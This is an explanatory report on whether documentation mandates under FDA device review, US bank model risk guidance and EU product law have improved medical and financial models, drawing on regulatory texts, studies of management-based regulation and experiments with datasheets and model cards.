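# Did documentation mandates for medical and financial machine learning improve the models?

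## What the rules require and how model quality is measured

Documentation mandates are rules, or less formal expectations from regulators, that people who build or use a model keep, submit or publish a written account of it. Models in medicine and finance turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a scan shows a tumour or that a borrower will stop paying. Some are machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from examples, and others are older statistical formulas. Three regimes have shaped how developers document them: device review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk, and European Union product law, which covers medical software and, more recently, credit scoring. Regulators hope that developers who must describe and justify a model will build a better one, but developers may instead spend that time on paperwork that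 doesn't change the model.

It is hard to tell which view is right, because nearly every model on the market complied. A company cannot lawfully sell most moderate-risk devices in the United States until FDA has reviewed a submission, so there is no group of undocumented devices to compare with the documented ones. US bank regulators issued their guidance on the same day to all the banks they supervised. A comparison of models before and after that day would also reflect the effects of better data, a calmer economy and the new capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

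In US medicine, the closest thing to a control group for documentation mandates is the software that Congress excluded from FDA regulation in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the exclusion covers some tools that give recommendations to clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. These tools do a different job from regulated software that reads a scan on its own, so a difference in performance between the two would be weak evidence about the effect of a mandate. No published study appears to compare similar models with and without one.

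### Writing, testing, outside review and publication

Documentation mandates often combine four separate requirements: writing, testing, outside review and publication. Writing means producing an account of what the model is for, what data went into it and what its limits are. Testing means finding out whether the model does its job. In outside review, someone other than the developer reads the account and can object. Publication makes some of the account available to customers, patients or researchers.

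The distinction between testing a model and documenting it matters when deciding what caused an improvement. Suppose a company tests its software at a new hospital because FDA reviewers expect data from more than one site, finds that the software misses tumours there, and retrains it. The test revealed the fault, and the company could have fixed it without writing anything down, even though the test report in the regulatory file makes the episode look like a success for documentation. Suppose instead that a reviewer reads a description of the training data, notices that it includes no children, and asks why the label mentions them. In that case the documentation did contribute, but only because someone outside the company read it.

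Mandates differ in how much writing, testing, outside review and publication they require. FDA review combines the first three with very little publication, while the US health department's rule on model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) for health-record software mostly required written documentation and disclosure to users.

### FDA review of medical devices

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how a product reaches the market. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by FDA staff, explains the routes to developers. Most medical image software is Class II (moderate risk) and usually goes through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer names a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and shows that the new product is substantially equivalent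 to it in intended use, technology and performance. FDA then "clears" the product. If a low- or moderate-risk product has no predicate, the manufacturer can file a De Novo request. If the request succeeds, it creates a new device type that later products can cite as their predicate. High-risk products need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must develop clinical evidence.

Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. It accounted for 1,376 of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. An earlier count of 1,247 devices, in FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, included 36 De Novo authorisations and 16 premarket approvals. The evidence on FDA-reviewed AI therefore mostly concerns a relative standard. Clearance means that a device compares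 well with an older one, but it doesn't establish how accurate either of them is.

The software part of a submission follows FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), which replaced guidance from 2005 and sets two levels of documentation. Enhanced documentation applies where a software failure could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, judged before the manufacturer adds any safeguards. Basic documentation applies to everything else. In FDA's webinar for manufacturers, *Final Guidance* (2023), officials gave a forehead thermometer as an example of Basic and a hospital ventilator as an example of Enhanced.

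At both levels the manufacturer submits:

- a description of the software and diagrams of its structure
- a risk management file, which lists foreseeable hazards and the measures against them
- a specification of what the software must do
- a history of tested versions
- a list of known faults that remain unfixed, with an assessment of how each affects safety and effectiveness

A manufacturer at the Enhanced level adds a design specification, which shows how the software carries out each requirement, and its complete plans for managing and maintaining the software. Both levels include full test protocols and results for the system as a whole. Enhanced documentation also includes the full test records for individual units of code and for their integration, which Basic documentation only summarizes.

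Most of this is ordinary software engineering. The guidance has four questions specific to machine learning: what methods the developer used, what data informed the model and where that data came from, what the developer did about bias and limitations, and how users will learn about the model's development and performance. Companies that commented on the draft had observed that it made few recommendations for machine learning.

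The legal force of these documents is mixed. FDA's guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. But a binding regulation required manufacturers to validate their designs, including software where appropriate, and keep a design history file. Since February 2026 those duties have come mainly from ISO 13485, an international quality standard that FDA has written into its rules. The 2023 guidance describes what documentation to submit and leaves the choice of development and testing methods to the manufacturer.

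Officials at the webinar said they expected developers to have the information at hand already. If they are right, preparing the submission takes a careful company little work and teaches it little, so any gain in quality has to come from the engineering practices that produced the records or from reviewers' questions. A careless company can still assemble a file late, but FDA warned that design records created retrospectively, or long after the work, could raise concerns about whether a developer controls its design process.

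Evidence of performance comes from a different part of the submission. Petrick and colleagues describe two main kinds. Standalone testing runs the model on a set of cases and compares its output with a reference diagnosis. A reader study measures how clinicians perform when using the device, and FDA generally requires one when a clinician has to interact with the device or interpret its output. In both, the central principle is that test cases must be independent of the training cases. Developers can break this rule without noticing. If one image of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the two are not independent, and the score comes out too high. A random split of one hospital's records has a similar flaw, since both halves share that hospital's scanners and practices. Petrick and colleagues prefer to split by site, or at least by time.

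FDA reviewers read the full 510(k), but the public sees only a summary. Sections of the full document range from a single page to 50 or more, according to FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*. The regulation governing the summary, eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, dates from 1992. It requires the names of the device and its predicate, a description of the device, its intended use and a comparison of the two technologies. If FDA also relied on performance data, the summary must include "a brief discussion" of the tests and the conclusions drawn from them. For clinical tests, this includes a description of the subjects where applicable. The regulation doesn't require the summary to report any specific measure of accuracy.

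Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when FDA added 211 AI devices to its public list, it released summaries but left out most of what companies had submitted. Clinicians at an FDA workshop said that information on training, testing and real-world performance was hard to understand or unavailable, according to *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024). Shick, Webber and colleagues acknowledged that much of the device information on FDA's website is written by manufacturers or for them. To address these problems, FDA has since drafted guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which includes an example model card and a sample 510(k) summary that contains one.

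### Model risk guidance for US banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance was not law, but separate capital rules explicitly required some banks to validate their models. Examiners used the guidance to assess how banks managed their models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it.

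SR 11-7 addresses the risk that a model is wrong and the risk that a sound model is used for something it was not built to do. The main defence against both is "effective challenge", which is critical review by competent people who have no stake in the result and enough influence to get the model changed. To check for that influence, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model or its use, which is a more demanding test than counting reports.

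Validation has three parts:

1. *Conceptual soundness.* Reviewers examine the theory, data, assumptions and choice of variables, and run further tests where the developer's evidence is thin. They may vary the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps.
2. *Ongoing monitoring.* The bank checks that the model still works as products, customers and markets change. It compares the output with that of other models and tracks how often staff override the model. If overrides are frequent, or if they consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.
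3. *Outcomes analysis.* The bank compares predictions with what then happened. A backtest is one form of this, and it must use a period that played no part in building the model.

The regulators expected banks to review each model at least once a year. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under tight constraints, until it had resolved them. The same principles applied to models bought from vendors, even if the vendor kept the code secret, in which case the bank had to rely more on testing the model from the outside.

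Under SR 11-7, model documentation had to be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. The regulators noted that developers who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and said banks should give them incentives to do so. The documents are read by validators, internal auditors, managers and government examiners. SR 11-7 did not call for publication, which is one reason outside researchers know much less about individual bank models than about individual medical devices.

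The guidance defined a model broadly, as almost any quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, including methods that rest partly on expert judgement. Many of the bank models that researchers have studied are statistical scorecards, not modern machine learning. A scorecard adds up a modest number of facts about a borrower, such as income, existing debt and missed payments, each multiplied by a fixed weight. An outsider can read the weights and question one that has the wrong sign. Reading the weights this way is not practical for a neural network with millions of parameters, so a documentation rule that worked well for scorecards might help neural networks less.

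### European conformity assessment

European law treats a model as a product that must meet legal requirements before it can carry the CE mark. For medical software, the main text is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The manufacturer compiles a technical file with the design, the risk analysis, the test results and a clinical evaluation, a structured review of the evidence that the device works in patients. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally requires assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that a European state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. The notified body, which the manufacturer pays, audits the manufacturer's quality system and, for the middle risk classes, reads only a sample of the technical files. A public summary of safety and clinical performance is compulsory only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so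 for most diagnostic software European patients have no equivalent of even the short FDA summary.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to document each system's purpose, design, training data, human oversight, accuracy measures and test results, and to include dated, signed test reports. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are classed as high-risk, but no notified body examines them. Instead, the developer checks its own system against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the documentation afterwards. The EU has since changed the dates from which these duties apply, so credit scoring under the Act has no track record to study yet. Under a separate, older rule, European banks need their supervisor's permission to use their own models to calculate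 capital.

| Regime | Writing | Testing | Outside review | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) | Full submission | Expected; type depends on the device | FDA staff, before sale | Short summary |
| SR 11-7 (2011–2026) | Development, validation and inventory records | Before use and continuing | Independent staff inside the bank; government examiners | None |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, most diagnostic software | Technical file | Software tests and clinical evaluation | Notified body, partly by sample | No public summary of tests |
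| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Technical documentation | Required | None before sale; authorities may inspect later | Database entry |

### Discrimination, calibration and other measures of quality

For a patient or a lender, model quality means how well the model does its job in real use. The Federal Reserve and OCC listed accuracy, discriminatory power, robustness and stability among the possible measures, and said the right one depends on the task. Two of these measures come up often in the evidence.

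*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases. Suppose a model gives three sick patients risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy patients scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick patient has the higher score in five; the exception is the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.5. The model's discrimination is therefore five out of six, or about 0.83. Statisticians call this number the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve on average.

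*Calibration* is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a bank's model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, about 20 of them should default. If 40 do, the model understated the risk by half.

A model can rank patients well but estimate their risks badly, or the reverse. If all five patients' scores in the first example were halved, every predicted risk would be halved too, but the order would stay the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.83. Order matters most for software that moves urgent scans to the front of a queue, while a bank that sets aside capital against expected defaults needs accurate probabilities.

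When a disease is rare, developers often add extra sick patients to the test set to save time and money. Petrick and colleagues note that this does not affect AUROC, sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model flags) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). But it greatly changes the share of alarms that are correct. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, nine in ten alarms are correct in a test set where half the patients are sick. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred is sick, the same model flags 9 sick and 99 healthy people in every thousand, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. A regulatory summary can therefore report the test results accurately without preparing a hospital for the number of false alarms.

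Quality also includes stability, meaning that a model keeps performing well in other places and later years. A single test before launch shows little about later performance. A good model is also free of harmful faults, such as a software error that attaches a result to the wrong patient.

### Recalls, backtests and capital as proxies

Researchers can rarely measure these qualities directly across many models, because companies hold the data. They use proxy measures instead, and each of these can change for reasons unrelated to quality.

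A recall is a correction or removal of a marketed device because it is faulty or breaks the rules. It happens only if someone uses the device, notices a problem, traces it to the device and acts. Poor discrimination can go undetected for years, since a tumour that the software missed looks much like one that a radiologist would have missed anyway. A low recall count is therefore weak evidence of good software. A high count is ambiguous, because some recalls concern labels or missing permissions rather than the model, and better records may raise the number of recalls by making faults easier to trace.

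Backtests come closer to measuring model quality because they compare predictions with outcomes. But defaults and trading losses tend to cluster, which makes the results hard to interpret. A model that puts the average default rate over a whole economic cycle at 2% will appear to overestimate defaults in a boom and underestimate them in a recession, even if its average is right. Trading models have a similar problem. Banks use them to estimate value-at-risk, a daily loss that they should rarely exceed. At the common 99% level, they should exceed it on two or three trading days a year. A bank that exceeds it on ten days in a year has probably underestimated its risk, unless one market shock caused most of the ten. A bank that never exceeds it over many years also has a poorly calibrated model, one that overestimates risk. The Federal Reserve and OCC cautioned that even well-designed backtests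 can give ambiguous results, and they asked banks to justify their choice of test.

Capital is the most indirect of the three measures. A bank's estimates of default risk feed into its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital it must hold. If risk-weighted assets rise after supervisors inspect a bank's models, the inspection has clearly had an effect, but the models may not have improved. Raising an estimate from 2% to 4% improves a model only if about 4% of the borrowers go on to default. If 2% default, the higher estimate makes the bank safer but the model less accurate. SR 11-7 allowed banks to make cautious adjustments of this kind, but warned that caution hinders good modelling when a bank treats it as a reason not to improve the model.

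## How required documents could change a model

A documentation mandate can improve a model only if it leads someone to act differently. For example, a developer may run another test, or a reviewer may object to a weak one.

Documentation mandates closely resemble what scholars of regulation call management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares this approach with the more familiar technology-based rules, which tell a firm which equipment or method to use, and performance-based rules, which set a result the firm must reach. A management-based rule instead makes the firm analyse its own risks, plan how to control them, and usually keep records. Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits problems where regulators cannot easily measure results and where firms differ too much for one method to fit them all. Both conditions hold for many medical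 and financial models. But they also make it hard for a regulator to tell whether a firm is managing its risks well, so a firm may do only the minimum without being caught.

### How a mandate could improve a model

Required documents would improve models most directly by making developers run tests they would otherwise skip. Companies already want their models to work, but they weigh the cost of looking for problems against the expected gain. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10% chance that an analysis will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so if the analysis costs $150,000, the firm won't do it. A rule that compels the analysis would uncover the saving in one case out of ten, and the firm would then act on it without further pressure.

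A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. Coglianese and Lazer report that about 80% of the plants in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Some would probably have done so without the law. A software company that must report accuracy by age group might likewise discover that its model does badly on patients over 80, and retrain it. But the company may not retrain the model if doing so would cost more than it would gain.

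Documents also give a reviewer something to challenge, provided the reviewer has the time and expertise. In 1996, for example, the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits at each one and record whether they met them. Its inspectors were in the plants continuously, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the plant's analysis of its hazards was incomplete. The sample was under 1% of plants and may not have been typical, but it shows that inspectors can see a document every day without challenging its substance.

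A third possible benefit comes from liability. The FDA requires manufacturers to list known software faults they have not fixed. A company that has listed a fault can hardly claim ignorance if the fault later harms a patient, so it may decide that fixing it is safer. But fear of liability can also discourage a company from looking for faults. Coglianese and Lazer extend their example by adding a 10% chance that the analysis will reveal a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million making it. The expected cost of $200,000 then exceeds the expected gain of $100,000, so the firm would avoid the analysis even if it were free. A rule that penalises known faults therefore works better if it also requires companies to search for faults, and if someone can judge whether they searched seriously.

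If developers publish their documents, buyers can use them to choose better products. Evidence from other fields is fairly encouraging. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015) describes a US law that made local water suppliers tell customers each year about breaches of drinking-water rules. Researchers found that the law cut later breaches by 30% to 44%. After restaurants in Los Angeles County began displaying hygiene grades in their windows, hygiene scores rose by more than 5%, and hospital admissions for digestive disorders fell by 20% where display was compulsory and 13% where it was voluntary.

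Unlike most model documentation, however, a hygiene grade comes from a public inspector, and customers can understand it at a glance. The public summary of a 510(k) submission comes from the manufacturer and need not report any particular measure of accuracy, so a hospital may have little to compare. Carrigan and Harrington also cite two critics of disclosure laws, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that people mostly fail to notice, read or understand what companies disclose. Hospitals and banks should do better than restaurant customers, but only if the documents contain comparable figures.

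Finally, documents preserve knowledge that staff need for monitoring. If a hospital measures a model's AUROC this year and gets 0.78, it needs the figure from launch and a description of the patients in the original test to know whether the model has deteriorated. The people who ran that test may have left by then, so a record can be valuable even if writing it did not improve the model at the time.

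### How a mandate could fail

A documentation mandate can fail to improve a model if the documents have little to do with the work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them to, then keep those procedures separate from what staff do. They called this decoupling. In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit.

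The FDA's inspections of fish processors, which must keep safety plans like those of meat plants, show how this can happen. Inspectors came once a year and examined a single product line. Coglianese and Lazer report that the line was not running in about half of the visits, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork. In model development, decoupling might mean that a compliance team fills in a validation template, perhaps accurately, after the engineers have finished, and no engineer ever reads it.

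Documentation can also draw effort away from work that is harder to check. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this problem in 1991 using a worker who has several tasks. If pay depends only on the tasks the employer can measure, the worker neglects the others, and stronger rewards can make the overall result worse. An examiner can much more easily see whether a file has a section on training data than whether the developers thought carefully about which patients the data leave out.

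A reported figure can also become less reliable once decisions depend on it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. A developer who knows that reviewers look at AUROC could pick test cases that are easy to tell apart, which would raise the score without changing the model. US factories must report their toxic releases to a public inventory, and Carrigan and Harrington note that researchers attribute part of the reported decline to misrepresentation. Plants whose chemical use falls below a threshold also stop reporting, so the totals omit whatever they still release. Banks have a similar incentive to report lower default estimates, which can reduce the capital they must hold, so researchers have compared German banks' estimates with actual defaults.

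Lastly, the file may describe a model that has since changed. The agriculture department's two largest inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review all the safety plans in their areas. Coglianese and Lazer thought plants would probably either keep their old plans until someone could review new ones, or change their plans and run for years without a review. A model developer has the same choice. It can put off retraining to avoid redoing the documents, which keeps a worse model in use, or it can retrain without updating the file, in which case anyone who monitors the model will compare it with the wrong version.

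### A worked example

Testing and paperwork often compete for the same staff. Suppose a model has 16 faults, and each 100 hours of testing lets the developer find and fix half of those that remain. After *h* hours of testing, 16 × (½)^(*h*/100) faults are left, so 300 hours reduces the number from 16 to 8, then 4, then 2.

If a mandate takes 200 of those 300 hours for paperwork, only 100 hours of testing remain and the model goes on sale with 8 faults. If the mandate leads the company to add 100 hours of testing to the original 300, 1 fault remains. These numbers are invented and are not estimates of how long developers spend on documentation. But the example shows that the same rule could halve the number of faults if the company hires more people, or quadruple it if existing staff have to do the paperwork in their testing time.

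A mandate could help careless developers most. Testing finds eight faults in the first 100 hours and only one in the fourth 100 hours, so a company that would otherwise have done no testing benefits far more from a compulsory 100 hours than one that already does 300. A careful company with a fixed budget may end up worse off. Average model quality across an industry could therefore change little even if the mandate changed many individual models.

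The example doesn't count faults that reviewers find by reading the documents. If the model still has 8 faults because of the paperwork, reviewers would have to catch 6 of them to match the result without a mandate. They might manage this because some faults, such as a lack of children in the training data, are easier to find by reading than by more testing on the same data.

### Evidence from factories, food plants and workplaces

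The best evidence on management-based regulation comes from toxic chemicals, because some US states adopted such rules in the 1990s and others did not. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without the rules. Plants in the 14 states with the rules reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Carrigan and Harrington put the reduction at 30%, but add that the difference had disappeared once the rules had been in force for six years. Perhaps the plants ran out of cheap improvements, or perhaps planning became routine. Either would be a reason to doubt that a documentation mandate keeps improving models.

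There is also some doubt that the rules caused the faster decline. In a 2007 review of a book to which Bennear contributed, the lawyer Jerry Speir noted that the states with the rules already had lower releases before the rules took effect. A constant gap would not explain Bennear's result, since the 2007 study compared changes in releases. But the earlier gap suggests that the states differed in other ways, such as public pressure on polluters, which could also have produced a faster decline. The study also relied on the plants' own reports of their releases.

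Other figures that supporters might quote are weaker, because they only compare conditions before and after a rule:

- *Meat and poultry.* Salmonella became 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product, after plants had to write safety plans. But the agriculture department introduced limits on salmonella at the same time, so the plans may not deserve the credit.
- *Chemical accidents.* Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. The main federal planning rule dates from 1992, halfway through that period.
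- *Toxic chemicals in Massachusetts.* Emissions fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999, which beat the national average. Many other New England states also beat it, without comparable planning laws.

Coglianese and Lazer, who collected these figures, acknowledge that they do not control for other causes.

A study of workplace safety in California comes closer to separating the effect of writing a plan from the effect of acting on it. The state requires employers to have a written injury prevention programme and to take specific steps, such as surveying their workplaces for hazards and fixing them. RAND, a research organisation, compared injury rates before and after inspections. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that injuries fell by 20%, or about one injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees, after inspectors cited employers for failing to take those steps. RAND found no such benefit when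 inspectors cited employers only for lacking the written programme, and those cases made up 80% of the citations. It also found no evidence that the statewide rate of workplace deaths fell after the rule took effect.

Inspectors did not cite employers at random, and employers with unfixed hazards may have had more injuries to prevent. The study covered only some sectors, including manufacturing and health care, and only inspections up to 2006, according to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*. Still, it is the most direct evidence from outside medicine and finance that enforcing the paperwork alone achieves little.

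A more recent study of a voluntary safety programme, *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026), found a similar pattern. Enrolling had only a weak and inconsistent link with injury rates. Firms that completed their action plans had up to 14% fewer injuries that led to lost working time, excluding COVID-19 cases. But these may have been the more committed firms, and the evaluators warn that some firms may have learned to handle or classify injury claims differently.

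Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, describe the gains from flexible rules in general as "marginal and at times only potential". Rules about models might produce larger gains, because developers can often test a model on stored data far more cheaply than a factory can rebuild a production line. But the gains might also be smaller, because a factory saves money by wasting fewer chemicals, while a developer may lose nothing from poor calibration if no customer measures it.

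### What each route predicts

If these explanations are right, they should leave different traces in the evidence on medical and financial models.

| Route | Documents | Recalls | Backtests | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | New tests, followed by changes to the model | Fewer for faults that tests can catch | Predictions closer to outcomes | Raw test records support the report |
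| Outside challenge | Objections and the developer's response | Fewer after closer review | Better after a reviewer forces a change | Examples of reviewers getting models changed |
| Liability | Shorter fault lists, or vaguer ones | Earlier, as firms act on known faults | More cautious estimates | Known faults fixed, or signs that staff avoided looking |
| Buyer choice | Published, comparable results | Fewer as buyers leave weak products | Little effect, since banks publish little | Purchasing staff use the documents |
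| Monitoring | Results from launch, kept up to date | More at first, because staff notice faults | Errors found and corrected sooner | Staff can show when performance changed |
| Decoupling | Complete but generic | No change | No change | Engineers do not use the documents |
| Effort drawn to what is checked | Strong only on required items | No fall for unchecked faults | Good only on the required test | Problems in areas that reviewers rarely examine |
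| Goodhart's law | Better results than outsiders obtain | No change | Estimates too low where low estimates save capital | Estimates rise when inspectors recalculate them |
| Outdated file | Describes an earlier version | Faults appear after updates | Accuracy declines over time | Model in use does not match its file |

Recalls are the hardest of these to interpret, because extra testing should reduce them while better monitoring may temporarily increase them. Similarly, according to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring can raise or lower the pollution that plants report, depending on how well regulators can verify it.

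Documents are hard to interpret on their own because a file that had no effect on the model can look as complete as a useful one. The dates and version history are more informative. If a test result comes before a change to the model, the test may have prompted the change, whereas a report written after the final version cannot have influenced that version.

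## What developers do when they must document

The dates on a file can show whether a document was written early enough to affect a model, but not what the developer did while writing or reading it. Researchers have studied this by watching developers at work and interviewing staff at regulated firms. The experiments are small, and they measured what developers noticed or wrote down, not how well their models then performed. Participants also read or wrote documents because a researcher asked them to, not because the law required it.

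### Experiments with developers

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a standard form for describing training data. A datasheet records where a dataset came from, what it contains and which uses suit it. Gebru and her colleagues hoped that datasheets would help developers choose suitable data and reduce unwanted bias. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested part of this idea on 23 machine-learning engineers, about a third of them students.

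Boyd gave each engineer the same fictional job. A jewellery chain wanted software that would find faces in its stores' camera footage and recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. The engineers also received 171 photographs. Boyd had picked them so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people, an imbalance that could make the software less accurate for women and people who aren't white, but described them to the engineers as a random sample of the training data. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Every engineer had about 25 minutes to plan an approach while thinking aloud, and Boyd asked about ethics only at the end of a follow-up interview.

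Without being prompted, seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem such as bias or a lack of consent, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. Chance could explain the gap, because random assignment would produce a difference at least this large in the datasheet's favour about 15% of the time even if the datasheet had no effect. But four of the seven first raised a problem while reading the datasheet, which suggests that it helped them.

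But part of the answer was already in the datasheet, which stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people shown had not necessarily agreed to this use. A company that writes a datasheet for a regulator has less reason to be so frank. The engineers also read a datasheet that someone else had written, so the experiment supports the idea that documents help a reviewer find problems, but it doesn't test whether writing one makes the writer think harder.

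Asking the engineers directly worked at least as well. By the end of the interview, 22 of the 23 had named an ethical problem; the exception was the one engineer who received a datasheet and didn't open it. Boyd concluded that simply asking developers about such problems could help a lot. Documentation mandates usually require the same questions every time, but Boyd suggested asking at irregular intervals, because a question that appears on every form may come to prompt "a habitual 'no'".

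*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (Bhat and colleagues, 2022) studied people as they wrote documentation, after first examining model cards that developers had already published. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, labels each model's description page a model card and offers instructions for writing one. Its cards contained about as much information as descriptions on the code-sharing site GitHub that never mentioned model cards. Only one of the Hugging Face cards in the sample discussed ethics or bias. Because labels and instructions had achieved so little, Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that displays the standard sections of a model card beside the developer's code. It explains what belongs in each section, links the text to the relevant code and points out empty sections before the developer exports the card.

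The researchers then gave 16 people who had experience building models an incomplete model card that contradicted the code in three places. Eight of them had the DocML tool. Each participant took about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card to match. Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, while none of the other eight did. Two of those three only noted that the model used race and ethnicity, and one of those two couldn't use DocML until the end of the second task because of a technical fault.

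DocML did not help people correct the card. Each group of eight had 24 chances to fix a planted error, three per person. The group with the tool fixed nine, and the group without it fixed ten. The participants were short of time and didn't know about the errors, but the same is often true of developers at work. The prompts led some people to cover more topics without making the existing text more accurate. An examiner who checks only that no section is empty would see the added topics and miss the remaining errors.

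The tool did seem to help developers keep records up to date. Six of the eight people without it changed the model card but not the notes beside the code, so the two no longer agreed. Only two people in the DocML group had this problem. Linking documents to code may therefore prevent outdated files better than asking developers to be careful.

In a third experiment, reported in *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems*, Piorkowski, González and colleagues (2020) tried to improve the writing itself. They recruited 19 model builders who had each recently finished a model, and gave them 20 minutes to write one section of that model's documentation for a reader with six months' experience in data science. Seven had no extra help, six first looked at finished examples, and six first answered questions about what the reader would need to know. Three experts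 then judged the results on nine qualities, including completeness, clarity and supporting evidence.

The experts' scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, but with so few people in each, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Still, the result does not support the idea that a better template or more guidance is enough to produce good documents. Some of the documents were too vague to be useful, and others relied on technical terms that the intended reader would not know.

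The nine qualities did not include whether the text was true. Data scientists in a related survey suggested adding correctness and trustworthiness. In the same survey, 35 data scientists rated sections of published model documents on a scale from −2 to 2. The section on conditions in which the model performs poorly scored below zero for supporting evidence in three of the five models with reported averages. One of the three was a breast cancer detector. Only a few people rated each section. A hospital would probably need to know when a model performs poorly more than it would need a clear statement of the model's purpose.

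### Documentation inside regulated firms

Interviews can cover months of real work, unlike a one-hour experiment. For *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020), Haakman, Cruz and colleagues interviewed 17 people at ING, a large European bank, including data scientists, engineers and two model risk advisers. For every model, the development team had to write a technical document that covered the method, inputs, outputs, performance measures and testing strategy, and explained why the team had chosen that model. Colleagues reviewed the document, and an independent risk team used it to assess the model.

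The staff said the documents let the risk team check a model against the rules, allowed others to reproduce the work, and helped new colleagues and users understand it. One data scientist thought documentation could also improve the model, because it gave the team a "helicopter view" of the whole project. This is one person's opinion, and Haakman and colleagues do not describe a model that changed because of documentation. Other staff found the documents necessary but far too time-consuming.

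ING's rules limited which models its teams could build. Staff had to be able to explain how a model reached its results, so in most situations they could not use "black-box" models. Explainable models are easier for a risk team to challenge, but they may rank borrowers less accurately than more complex ones. The interviews contain no performance figures, so they don't show whether ING gained or lost from the restriction.

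The quality of the challenge also depended on what the reviewers knew. ING's risk teams had long experience with economic and statistical models, but at first they lacked the expertise to assess machine learning with confidence. Even a complete document is of limited use to a reviewer who cannot tell whether the right tests were run.

Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, found less evidence that documents shaped the work. Between April and December 2025, they interviewed 14 people in the European Union about meeting the data quality requirements of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Several worked on models in banking, one worked on disease prediction, and four held legal or compliance jobs in the audit industry.

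Interviewees said that teams usually wrote datasheets and model cards after the fact, and that the documents soon went out of date. One data scientist, who validated models at a bank, spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that put the technical work into plain language, and called reconstructing why a model used certain data "detective work." An engineer drew diagrams of the system's data flow only when something went wrong. One compliance specialist described teams that felt free to do as they liked between a lawyer's approval of the first design and the next major review.

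All this resembles decoupling, in which the paperwork and the engineering proceed separately. But teams preparing for an audit did discover that they had conflicting records of the same data, and some could not trace the data to its source. Errors in the source data would then be hard to find, so an audit that forced a team to repair its records could improve later models. Wang and colleagues don't report whether that happened.

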